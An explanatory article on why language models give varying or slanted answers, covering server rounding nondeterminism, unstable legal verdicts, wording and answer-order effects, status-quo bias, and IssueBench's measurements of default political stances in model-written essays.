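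The order of these additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its programs divide up the sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip in use. The number of other users' requests can therefore change the rounding, although their words do not get into the answer. As a result, the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

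A model's calculations are repeatable as long as the batch of requests processed together is the same, but users cannot control the batch. Engineers had often blamed differing outputs on the unpredictable order in which a chip's many processors finish, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the cause in ordinary text generation. When its researchers repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs these models, the results were identical.

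Small rounding differences usually have no visible effect, because the most probable token leads by a wide margin. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answered the same question twice with greedy decoding. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model wrote "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have".

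A change of several percentage points is consistent with a single rounding step. The model used a 16-bit number format, in which scores between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart. Two tokens whose scores differ by 0.125 have probabilities in a ratio of e^0.125, or 1.133, and 49.75 divided by 43.91 is also 1.133. In the 60/40 tourist-tax example, the scores differ by about 0.4, so rounding would seldom change the outcome. If the split were 50.1 to 49.9, the essay's position could depend on how many other people were using the server.

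Yuan and colleagues measured how often such differences occur by running four small models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On one set of maths problems, a DeepSeek reasoning model gave different texts for more than 90% of the problems. In a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven significant digits instead of two or three, the figure was 2.2%.

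The differences could also affect whether an answer was correct. On 30 competition problems, the reasoning model's accuracy in the 16-bit format had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. For the two models without long reasoning, it was below 2 points. Reasoning models write much longer texts, so rounding has more chances to change a token, and the study found that their two most likely tokens often had very similar probabilities.

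### The cost of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab's fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

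LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the results can still differ between types of GPU, and proposes a version that gives identical results across them.

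Yuan and colleagues suggest greater numerical precision instead. Using 32-bit numbers throughout doubles the memory and time a model needs. Their compromise stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of the texts differed between set-ups. Both remedies require control of the server, which users of a commercial service don't have.

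Identical answers make research easier to check, but they do not remove a slant. When a model is almost evenly divided on an issue, rounding differences produce some essays on each side, and a fully repeatable server would make every essay take the same side.

### The same dispute twenty times

The first difference between the Feynman texts was harmless, because both descriptions of his birthplace are true. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeated questions where a change of answer matters. They took 500 cases from US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, so even experts disagreed about the outcome. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original decisions in training.

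Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then asked three models to reason step by step about which party should win and, in a follow-up request, to name the winner. They gave each model every case 20 times, with the temperature at zero and the other settings as deterministic as possible. They called a model unstable on a case if even one of the 20 answers named a different winner.

| Model | Cases with at least one different answer | Agreement with the court's decision |
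|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

The percentages of unstable cases overstate how often a user would notice a contradiction. If a model favours one party 95% of the time, 20 requests have a 64% chance of producing at least one answer for the other party, but two requests will produce contradictory answers only 9.5% of the time. In many of the unstable cases for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, almost all of the 20 answers agreed.

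A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments or interests differently. In a dispute about free speech in business, for example, the models upheld or rejected a restriction depending on whether they found that it went no further than necessary, a vague standard set by law.

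Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not inspect the commercial systems to find the cause of the instability. They suggested rounding and differences between servers as possible causes, several months before Thinking Machines Lab published its explanation. Either could have changed a word at many points in a long, step-by-step analysis. The difficulty of the cases explains only a small part of the instability. All three models were unstable on 24 cases, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated, but most of the unstable cases differed from model to model.

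They also tested o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, on 50 of the cases. It was unstable on 14 of them (28%, plus or minus 12 points). o1 was probably more stable than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o ran at temperature zero. A lower temperature therefore doesn't guarantee that one model will be more consistent than another.

Consistency did not make the answers much more accurate either. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times in nearly 90% of the cases, but agreed with the courts only slightly more often than chance. The cases had divided the judges, so a high score was unlikely. More surprisingly, the models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time. Similar training could explain this, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also suggest that each case summary may have been slanted towards one party.

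### Newer models

The models in the legal experiment date from 2024. Later tests, mostly on other tasks, found lower but nonzero rates of change. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on judgments such as whether a text was harmful. The researchers chose items the models were likely to be uncertain about and set the temperature to zero where possible. Depending on the model, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed. These figures are averages over exact repeats, prompts with a meaningless string of characters added, and pairs of arguments in reversed order, so they don't measure server effects alone.

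In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate at which verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still had a flip rate of 50% on one question. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found more consistent results when 12 models repeated their judgements five times at temperature zero. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every combination of model and prompt.

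Part of the variation between these figures probably comes from the questions. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) asked the open model gpt-oss-120b 426 questions about documents, repeating each 20 times, as many times as in the legal experiment. The model's answers varied on only 20 questions (4.7%). Its most frequent answer was correct 96.5% of the time, so most of these questions were much easier for it than a split court decision. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives more direct evidence that close calls cause the variation. A model called Jev marked answers against a list of criteria in five separate runs, and its verdict changed only where the average probability of "met" was between 40% and 60%.

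*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash with repeated questions about contracts. The model gave conflicting labels in 6 of 90 comparisons under one set of conditions and 9 of 90 under another.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 15 split court decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, including five from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. They varied the arguments instead of repeating identical requests. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote the case for each party, and 20 judges then decided who should win. The judges included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, some with more than one reasoning setting.

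Each advocate was equally likely to argue for either party, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits had counted. Instead, the more successful advocate in a pair won between about 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In pairings of the strongest and weakest advocates, the figure ranged from 63% to over 90%. Seeing the arguments from the real case made little difference to the advocates' results, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as legal content. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes in how a question is set out can also alter a model's legal conclusions.

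Some judges were less easily swayed, but Suttle and Lillis warn that this doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because a judge that tossed a coin would also give every advocate the same success rate.

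## The same policy statement in six grammatical forms

Two advocates who argue the same case differ in their reasons as well as their phrasing, so the legal experiments can't isolate the effect of phrasing. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) changed only the grammar. They rewrote 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties, in up to six ways each. Four of the rewrites should keep the meaning and two should reverse it. The table shows one statement in every form, omitting the words "upon entry" from the end.

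| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate |
| Passive | Same | Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organizers of events |
| It-cleft | Same | It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request |
| Wh-cleft | Same | What the organizers of events should be able to request is a vaccination certificate |
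| Support verb | Same | Organizers of events should be able to make a request for a vaccination certificate |
| Negation | Reversed | Organizers of events should not be able to request a vaccination certificate |
| Opposite | Reversed | Organizers of events should be unable to request a vaccination certificate |

A cleft splits a sentence in two to emphasise one part of it. A support verb construction replaces a verb with a weaker verb and a noun, so "request" becomes "make a request". Some statements do not allow every form, so the 239 statements produced only 194 passives and 122 support verb versions, but nearly all of them had both types of cleft. The negations and opposites came from an existing dataset. A small Qwen model wrote the other four forms, and the researchers checked them by hand.

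The examples suggest that the six forms have only approximately the same meaning. The passive version is clumsy and lacks an article, and the it-cleft could imply that organizers should ask for this document rather than another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in meaning may remain, so part of the effect may come from odd phrasing or a change of emphasis.

### Issue, wording and chance

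The researchers told each model it was a voter and asked it for a single digit from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They tested four small open models: Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion. They sampled 30 digits per prompt at a temperature of 0.8.

The political questionnaire study by Debevc and colleagues split the noise in a model's answers into sampling and wording. Huang and colleagues add a third part, the differences between issues:

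- Issue: the variance of the average rating from one statement to another.
- Wording: the average of (ȳ₀ − ȳ₁)²/2 over all statements, where ȳ₀ is the mean rating of the original and ȳ₁ that of the rewrite.
- Sampling: the average variance of the 30 ratings of a single prompt.

To express a part in scale points, they double it and take the square root. If a statement averages 5.5 in its original form and 4.5 as a cleft, its wording variance is 1²/2 = 0.5, and √(2 × 0.5) gives back the one-point difference. Over many statements, this figure is a root mean square, in which large shifts count for more than small ones. The results for the smaller Gemma model were as follows:

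| Rewrite | Between issues | Between wordings | From sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| It-cleft | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Wh-cleft | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Support verb | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Negation | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Opposite | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Phrasing the statement as a cleft typically moved the rating by 1.2 points, more than half of the typical difference between two unrelated issues. Sampling noise was much smaller, and averaging 30 answers reduces it to less than 0.1 points but does not reduce the effect of the cleft.

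For negations and opposites, a consistent model should give the mirror-image rating, such as 2 instead of 6. The researchers presumably reversed the scale before comparing, though the printed formula does not include that step. Huang and colleagues conclude that the issue remains the main source of variation. That holds for every rewrite that preserves meaning, but for negations and opposites, wording accounted for more variation than the issue did in three of the four models, sometimes only slightly more. Inconsistency also reduces the variation due to the issue, because if a model agrees equally with a statement and its negation, the two ratings average 4 after the reversal, whatever the issue.

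### How often the stance flips

A one-point shift matters most when it crosses the midpoint. Huang and colleagues counted a stance as clear only if the 95% confidence interval of the average rating lay entirely below 3.7 or above 4.3. They counted a flip when both versions had clear stances but the stances were inconsistent, for example when the model agreed with both a statement and its negation. They excluded any pair with an unclear stance from the calculation.

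For single rewrites, the flip rate ranged from 3.5% to 27.0% in the smaller Gemma model and from 0% to 19.0% in the larger one. The ranges for Qwen were 0% to 23.0% and 0% to 14.3%. Support verbs caused the fewest flips, while the meaning-reversing rewrites caused more than the meaning-preserving ones. The researchers also combined rewrites in pairs, which generally raised the rates:

| Model | Two meaning-preserving rewrites | One preserving, one reversing | Negation and opposite together |
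|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.6–16.1% | 28.3–37.3% | 32.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0–1.9% | 10.0–33.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.8–16.7% | 21.7–48.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0–3.1% | 8.3–28.6% | 6.5% |

The last column covers phrases such as "should not be unable to", in which the two reversals cancel out. In the larger models, combinations that kept the meaning almost never changed a clear stance. Negation with a wh-cleft had the highest flip rates in three of the four models, at 29% to 48%. Template writers can often choose between a positive and a negative form, such as "keep the tourist tax" and "not abolish the tourist tax". In models of this size, that choice is riskier than the choice between active and passive.

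### Why larger models look steadier

Part of the larger models' advantage comes from how the study counts flips. The smaller Gemma model took a clear stance nearly every time, but the larger one did so in only slightly more than half of cases. The larger Qwen model did so in 40% to 56% of cases, depending on the form. The larger models' flip rates therefore leave out many of the statements on which a small push could most easily change the model's stance.

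The shifts in scale points, which include all statements, show a smaller improvement. Meaning-preserving rewrites moved the larger Gemma model's ratings by 0.5 to 0.9 points, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for the smaller model. But the larger model's ratings also differed less between issues. The it-cleft's effect was about 57% of that difference in both models, while the passive's effect was proportionally smaller in the larger model.

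Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) attribute a model's stability across paraphrases more to training and reasoning design than to size alone. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, they gave five models 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each and allowed only "yes", "no" or "neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable. Llama 3 70B was among the more sensitive, although it is far larger than any model in the grammar experiment.

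### Tracing the shift inside the model

Huang and colleagues also used a method called activation patching to look for the place in the network where the shift could be undone. A model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers ran the original statement and saved the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. Then they ran the rewritten statement, replaced one layer's activations with the saved ones, and measured how far the ratings moved back toward the original. If the original gets a 6, the cleft a 3 and the patched run a 5, the patch has undone two thirds of the shift.

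Replacing the whole output of a middle or late layer restored the original ratings best. Replacing only one of the layer's two components, either the one that draws on earlier words or the one that processes the result, worked much less well. Success at the final layer is guaranteed, because the model calculates its answer from that output alone. But the results for the middle layers suggest that the stance has largely formed by then and that later layers mostly pass it on.

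The pattern was broadly similar for meaning-preserving and meaning-reversing rewrites. For the reversing ones, the researchers used only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its rating, so those tests show where the model represents a negation it has understood and can't explain its failures. The researchers also caution that the method finds places where a shift can be undone, which may not be where the shift begins.

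### Why another study found more noise

The three-part split comes from Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, though their own results were divided very differently among the three parts. They used questions that ask for a numerical estimate, about subjects such as transport, personal finance and nutrition. Each question had 12 versions with different details, such as a different income, and these versions replaced the political issues. They made ten paraphrases by translating the prompt through a chain of languages and back into English. They then collected 25 answers per prompt from five Llama and Gemma models at a temperature of 1, about 1.77 million answers in all.

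In the two smallest Llama models, the details of the question accounted for only about 20% of the variance and the wording for little, so most of the variance was sampling noise. In the larger models, the details accounted for about half. Sampling played a much smaller role in the results of Huang and colleagues. Their figures for meaning-preserving rewrites, converted to percentages of variance, are 2% to 10% for sampling and 7% to 29% for wording.

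The form of the answer explains part of this difference. An estimate can be almost any number, but a rating has only seven possible values, and these models often put nearly all the probability on one or two of them. The estimation study also used a higher temperature, and Kunievsky and Evans found that lowering it reduced the part of the variation that came from sampling.

The choice of questions also affects the percentages, because they have to add up to 100. The issues in the grammar experiment have a variance of roughly 2.25, so a wording variance of 0.6 would be about a fifth of the total. If the issues were more alike and had a variance of only 0.4, the same wording effect would make up 60% of the total (leaving sampling aside). We can therefore infer little about one set of questions from another set's percentages, but shifts in scale points are easier to compare.

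The two studies also seem to disagree about model size. Kunievsky and Evans found that wording had more influence, relative to the content of the question, in their larger models. They explain that the smallest models hardly responded to the prompt at all, including its phrasing. The smaller Gemma and Qwen models in the grammar experiment responded strongly to the issue, so a larger model could become steadier across wordings.

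### Yes, no and the first option

Besides the statement itself, the answers a prompt permits can introduce a slant. When Cheung, Maier and Lieder asked models about moral dilemmas in 2025, the models often gave the same answer to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people did not show this bias.

A model may answer "yes" because it favours the word itself, favours the first option, or tends to affirm whatever the question proposes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) separated these causes in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. (This is not the Huang who led the grammar study.) Huang collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying, at a temperature of 1. He switched between "approve" and "oppose", reversed the order of the printed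 answers, and in some versions replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning showed the strongest bias, which was toward the word "no". With "yes" printed first, the model supported the same action 91 percentage points less often when support meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". With "no" printed first, the gap was 49 points. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the bias toward the word itself, and the other 21 points of the larger gap come from "no" being printed last. These estimates are based on fewer usable answers than planned. When the model reasoned before answering, the 91-point gap shrank by 70 points.

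OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, would have passed this test, since its gap was only 8 points and could have been due to chance. But when the answers were labelled with neutral letters, it favoured the affirmative one by 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this preference in the yes/no format. The usual precaution of reversing the question and the order of the answers would not have revealed it. The biases in the study were generally largest on dilemmas where the model had almost no preference between the answers, and disappeared where it had a strong one.

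Order also matters when the options are descriptions instead of "yes" and "no". Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They wrote 32 versions of the prompt for each of 180 triplets, combining two kinds of label, two orders for the labels and for the sets, "closer" or "farther", and a request for an explanation or for no explanation. An unbiased model would choose the first option half the time, but GPT-4, at temperature zero, chose it in 63% of cases. When letters served as labels, it chose B over C in 74% of cases. In the most biased version, which simply asked whether B or C was closer to A, it chose B 92% of the time.

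Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the preference for a particular label but raised the preference for the first option from 54% to 73%. Telling the model that the order was random did not help. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) reports that in a larger experiment with 64,800 trials, the first option won 64% of the time, and combining the different versions brought this down to 50%. The balanced design makes such a result likely because each set comes first equally often, so neither can gain from its position.

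Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) point out in *Fragile preferences* that this remedy can hide a preference at temperature zero. Suppose a model sampled at temperature 1 picks option X 80% of the time when X comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, X wins about 58% of the time, which shows a mild preference. At temperature zero, the same model always picks whichever option comes first, so X wins exactly half the time. They therefore recommend sampling both orders repeatedly at a higher temperature.

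Their own experiments compared résumés and paint colours for a child's room, using nine models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models tended to favour the first option when all the options were good and a later one when they were poor. A template that always lists the case for a policy before the case against it could therefore bias responses in different directions on different issues.

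### Existing policies and new ones

A prompt may also mention whether a policy is already in force. Wynes, Shah and Milardović tested whether this detail matters in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). In one example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a user who works in politics is considering a rule that would stop wind turbines while birds are migrating. The rule would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against introducing it. When the rule already exists and the user is considering repeal, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

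The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind, which combined four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. The trade-off ranged from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and at each step the plan appeared in two versions, one new and one already in place. This made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 in total. Another model sorted the replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots advised going ahead with existing plans about 70% of the time, but with new ones 34% of the time. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

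DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that models were "7.5 times more likely" to recommend staying the course, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The rate itself only roughly doubled, from 34% to 70%. The odds calculated from those two averages (34/66 and 70/30) differ by a factor of about 4.5. The published ratio is presumably higher because it compares answers within the same scenario and chatbot, which usually gives a higher ratio than comparing overall averages.

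The result agrees with an earlier test in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), in which models chose how to divide a budget between highways and car safety. The models favoured whichever of four divisions the prompt described as the current one, although GPT-4o did so less than the others. However, ScholarPeer notes that the climate study found no strong sign of this effect for recipes or home heating.

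Whether this lean counts as bias is debatable. "Existing" and "new" describe different situations, and changing an established policy has downsides that the prompt may not mention. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests that favouring the status quo may be good for things like proven medical advice. The lean is easier to call bias when the description comes from a template. If a template asks whether each of 10,000 towns should introduce a tourist tax, it would push all the answers against the tax, even for towns that already have one.

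### From a digit to an essay

Most of these experiments recorded a digit, a word or a choice between options. A rating of 5 for a tourist tax means that the model slightly agrees with it, but doesn't show which arguments an essay would contain or how much space the essay would give to the other side. Two wordings could also produce the same rating but lead to different reasons.

Short free-text verdicts preserve much of a model's stance. When Haonan Huang let models state their decision on a dilemma in their own words, two other models judged that 97.5% of the 23,035 answers took a clear side. Across the dilemmas, these verdicts correlated strongly with detailed numerical ratings (the median correlation was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The format removed the printed answers that a model could favour, but the scenarios stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether free text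 also protects against the effects of rewording an issue.

How well a model's rating predicts its essay also depends on what the user asks for. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compared several kinds of request on the same topics, including 50 public policy questions. Models told to argue for one side did so almost regardless of their own position, but they followed a user's stated preference less when the user wanted advice on a real decision. A cleft sentence that moves a rating by a point may therefore have little effect on an essay when the prompt assigns the side, and more when the model chooses it.

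## Requests for essays on 212 political issues

Many people ask for an essay or a blog post about a subject without saying which side it should take, and the model may then write in favour, against, or neutrally. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) measured which stance models take across a thousand ways of making the request. Unlike experiments with single-sentence rewrites, which show how much a change of wording can move a stance, this study shows how much of a stance stays the same.

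### Prompts from real conversations

The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations. After they removed irrelevant and non-English messages, GPT-4 picked out 32,100 about politics. A program grouped similar messages into 396 clusters. The researchers discarded spam and other unsuitable clusters and took one issue, such as "the legalization of marijuana", from each of the rest. This gave them 212 issues.

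About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into templates by replacing the subject with a slot. They deleted words that asked for a particular stance but kept everything else, including spelling mistakes. A request for "a positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by the slot. The 3,916 different templates they produced include requests for "a very bad and chaotic rap" as well as essays, stories and film scripts.

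Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining these with the 3,916 templates gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts. Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates in their own tests, which gave 636,000 prompts.

The researchers tested eight models in November 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. Each model answered every prompt five times at temperature 1. In July 2025 they added Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3, with one answer per prompt at temperature 0. All ten models are well behind current models.

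Llama 3.1 70B then sorted the millions of responses into six categories: only for, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. On 500 responses that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, it had a macro F1 score of 0.77. This measure gives every category equal weight and is 1 for a perfect classifier. In most of its errors, the classifier confused "only" and "mostly", and merging those categories raised the score to 0.88. It almost never mistook a text in favour for one against.

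### A majority stance on most issues

The researchers counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its responses fell into one category. With neutral framing, every model had a clear stance on more than 70% of the issues. The table covers the largest model from each family and combines the "only" and "mostly" categories.

| Model | For | Neutral | Against | No majority |
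|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 32 |
| Grok-3-mini | 59 | 78 | 37 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 50 | 63 | 46 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 52 |

GPT-4o-mini's essays therefore took a side on 111 issues, just over half. Some of these are unsurprising, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism, but at least 86 of the 111 concern other subjects. The positions the essays supported most consistently included gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

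The count probably understates how often a model leaned one way. If 45% of the responses on an issue were entirely in favour and another 45% mostly in favour, the issue would count as having no majority, although 90% of the responses leaned in favour.

Sampling noise can't explain these majorities. The first eight models each wrote 5,000 responses per issue in the neutral framing. Even if the five responses to each template always took the same stance, the typical error would be less than 2 percentage points. Röttger and colleagues also found that a smaller set of templates would have given much the same aggregate result for each issue. A stance that persists across requests for essays, raps and film scripts doesn't come from the wording of any one request.

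Individual templates may still have a large effect. Suppose that 60% of a model's responses on an issue are favourable. Each of the 1,000 templates might produce favourable texts 60% of the time, or 600 might always produce them and the other 400 never. In the second case, someone who uses one template 10,000 times gets either 10,000 favourable texts or none. Röttger and colleagues left the study of this variation to future research.

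### A short phrase that reverses the default

The essays usually matched the positive or negative framing of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly in favour of 167 of the 212 issues (79%) when the framing was positive and mainly against 197 (93%) when it was negative. The two models that followed the framing least often did so on about 58% of issues.

These figures also show that a short phrase in the prompt, such as "being a bad idea", can reverse a model's default stance. GPT-4o-mini had a favourable majority on 67 of the 212 issues in the neutral framing. In the negative framing, it had an unfavourable majority on all but 15 issues, so its stance must have reversed on at least 52 of the 67. This doesn't mean that wording causes the default, since the two framings are different requests.

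A model's default stance still affected the essays it wrote on request. On 77 positively framed issues, most of GPT-4o-mini's responses supported the issue but also mentioned drawbacks, and on 86 negatively framed ones, most mentioned benefits. Across all ten models, the more often a model wrote one-sidedly in favour of an issue by default, the less often it wrote one-sidedly against it on request (a correlation of −0.58). A user who disagrees with the default may therefore get a weaker essay than one who shares it.

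### How similar the models were

Röttger and colleagues describe the models' biases as "strikingly similar". They compared the models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two models' responses fall into the categories in the same proportions and 1 if their responses never share a category. The average across issues was below 0.03 for every pair of models and below 0.01 for pairs from the same family.

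A divergence of 0.03 means that the models had much the same pattern of stances, but their proportions could still differ noticeably on some issues. For example, if one model wrote 60% of its essays for a tourist tax and 40% against, and another did the reverse, the divergence would be 0.029. The models differed most on Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, both from Chinese developers, usually wrote positively about China's political system, while the other models wrote more negatively.

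*MillStone* (2025) provides a partial check, using nine models and questions on which they rarely refused to pick a side. The models were nearly unanimous on only 26 issues, about a quarter of the total. On the US penny, seven models overwhelmingly answered that it should be withdrawn, while Llama 3.1 8B always answered that it should be kept. A direct question may magnify small differences, since two models could write similarly balanced essays about the penny but choose opposite sides when asked to pick one.

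Where the models agreed, they were usually closer to Democratic voters in the US than to Republican ones. For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues had data from iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. On a scale from −1 (everyone against) to +1 (everyone for), the models were on average 0.27 from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters. However, the site's users are volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole.

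All the prompts were in English, which is another fixed choice. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had models write on 60 issues in English and Chinese. On issues related to China, the prompt's language influenced the stance more than the developer's country did. On US governance and foreign policy, the developer's country predicted the stance better.

### Replacing the templates

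Although IssueBench varies the request a thousand times, each issue has only one neutral name. If that name favours a side, it does so in every template, so adding templates won't reveal the problem. Chalkidis (2026) investigated this in *Templated or fully synthetic?* by comparing templates with prompts a model wrote from scratch.

The study covered immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three conflicts: Israel–Palestine, Russia–Ukraine and the US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Its prompts requested writing, information or the model's opinion. For each topic, Chalkidis assembled 450 templated prompts, a third neutral and the rest divided between the two sides. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote another 450 per topic, divided the same way, using 20 real messages as examples.

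Three people and three models then ranked the prompts within each of 120 sets by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each set contained one real prompt, one templated prompt and one generated by Claude. Ties were possible, and a lower rank means a more realistic prompt.

| | Real | Templated | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first places, people | 39.2% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Mean rank, people | 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
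| Share of first places, models | 39.5% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Mean rank, models | 1.71 | 2.26 | 1.56 |

Three people found the generated prompts about as realistic as the real ones, and the templated prompts less realistic. This evidence is limited because all three worked on AI-related topics, their rankings agreed only weakly, and 83% of the rankings contained ties. The models distinguished more sharply between the types of prompt. A model may answer differently when it recognises a prompt as a test, but Chalkidis did not examine whether this happened.

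### Different prompts, different leanings

Chalkidis sent the templated and generated prompts to two models from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini and xAI's Grok 4.3. Three other models judged each response by majority vote. A response scores 2 if it supports one side exclusively, 1 if it mostly supports that side, and 0 if it is neutral. Responses that support the other side get negative scores. The table gives GPT 5.4 mini's average score for neutral prompts on four topics, first for the templated prompts and then for the generated ones.

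| Topic (side favoured) | Information | Opinion | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (urgent action) | 1.63 / 0.39 | 1.03 / 0.30 | 1.56 / 0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine (Ukraine) | 0.79 / 0.06 | 1.16 / 0.26 | 1.36 / 0.02 |
| Immigration (openness) | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.46 / 0.00 |
| Israel–Palestine (Palestine) | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.00 |

Across all six topics, GPT 5.4 mini's responses averaged 0.48 points from neutral with templated prompts and 0.07 with generated ones. The figures for Grok 4.3 were 0.36 and 0.05. Climate change and Russia–Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference for GPT 5.4 mini. On the other four topics, the two kinds of prompt differed by about 0.1 points on average.

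Chalkidis attributes the difference mainly to the filler, the text that goes into the slot. A filler has to name the topic, fit every template, and still make sense when the researcher adds "being justified" or "not being justified". Few phrases do all this without favouring a side. The neutral filler for the climate prompts was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which could imply that the problem requires a response. An earlier version, which Chalkidis rejected, began with "the severity of" and produced an even stronger lean. Only the filler changed between the two versions, so the comparison is good evidence for this explanation.

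### One pair of prompts

Two of Chalkidis's examples about Russia and Ukraine show what else may differ. Both are supposed to be neutral requests for information:

- Templated: "What is the essence of the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine?"
- Generated: "Can you explain what the Budapest Memorandum was?"

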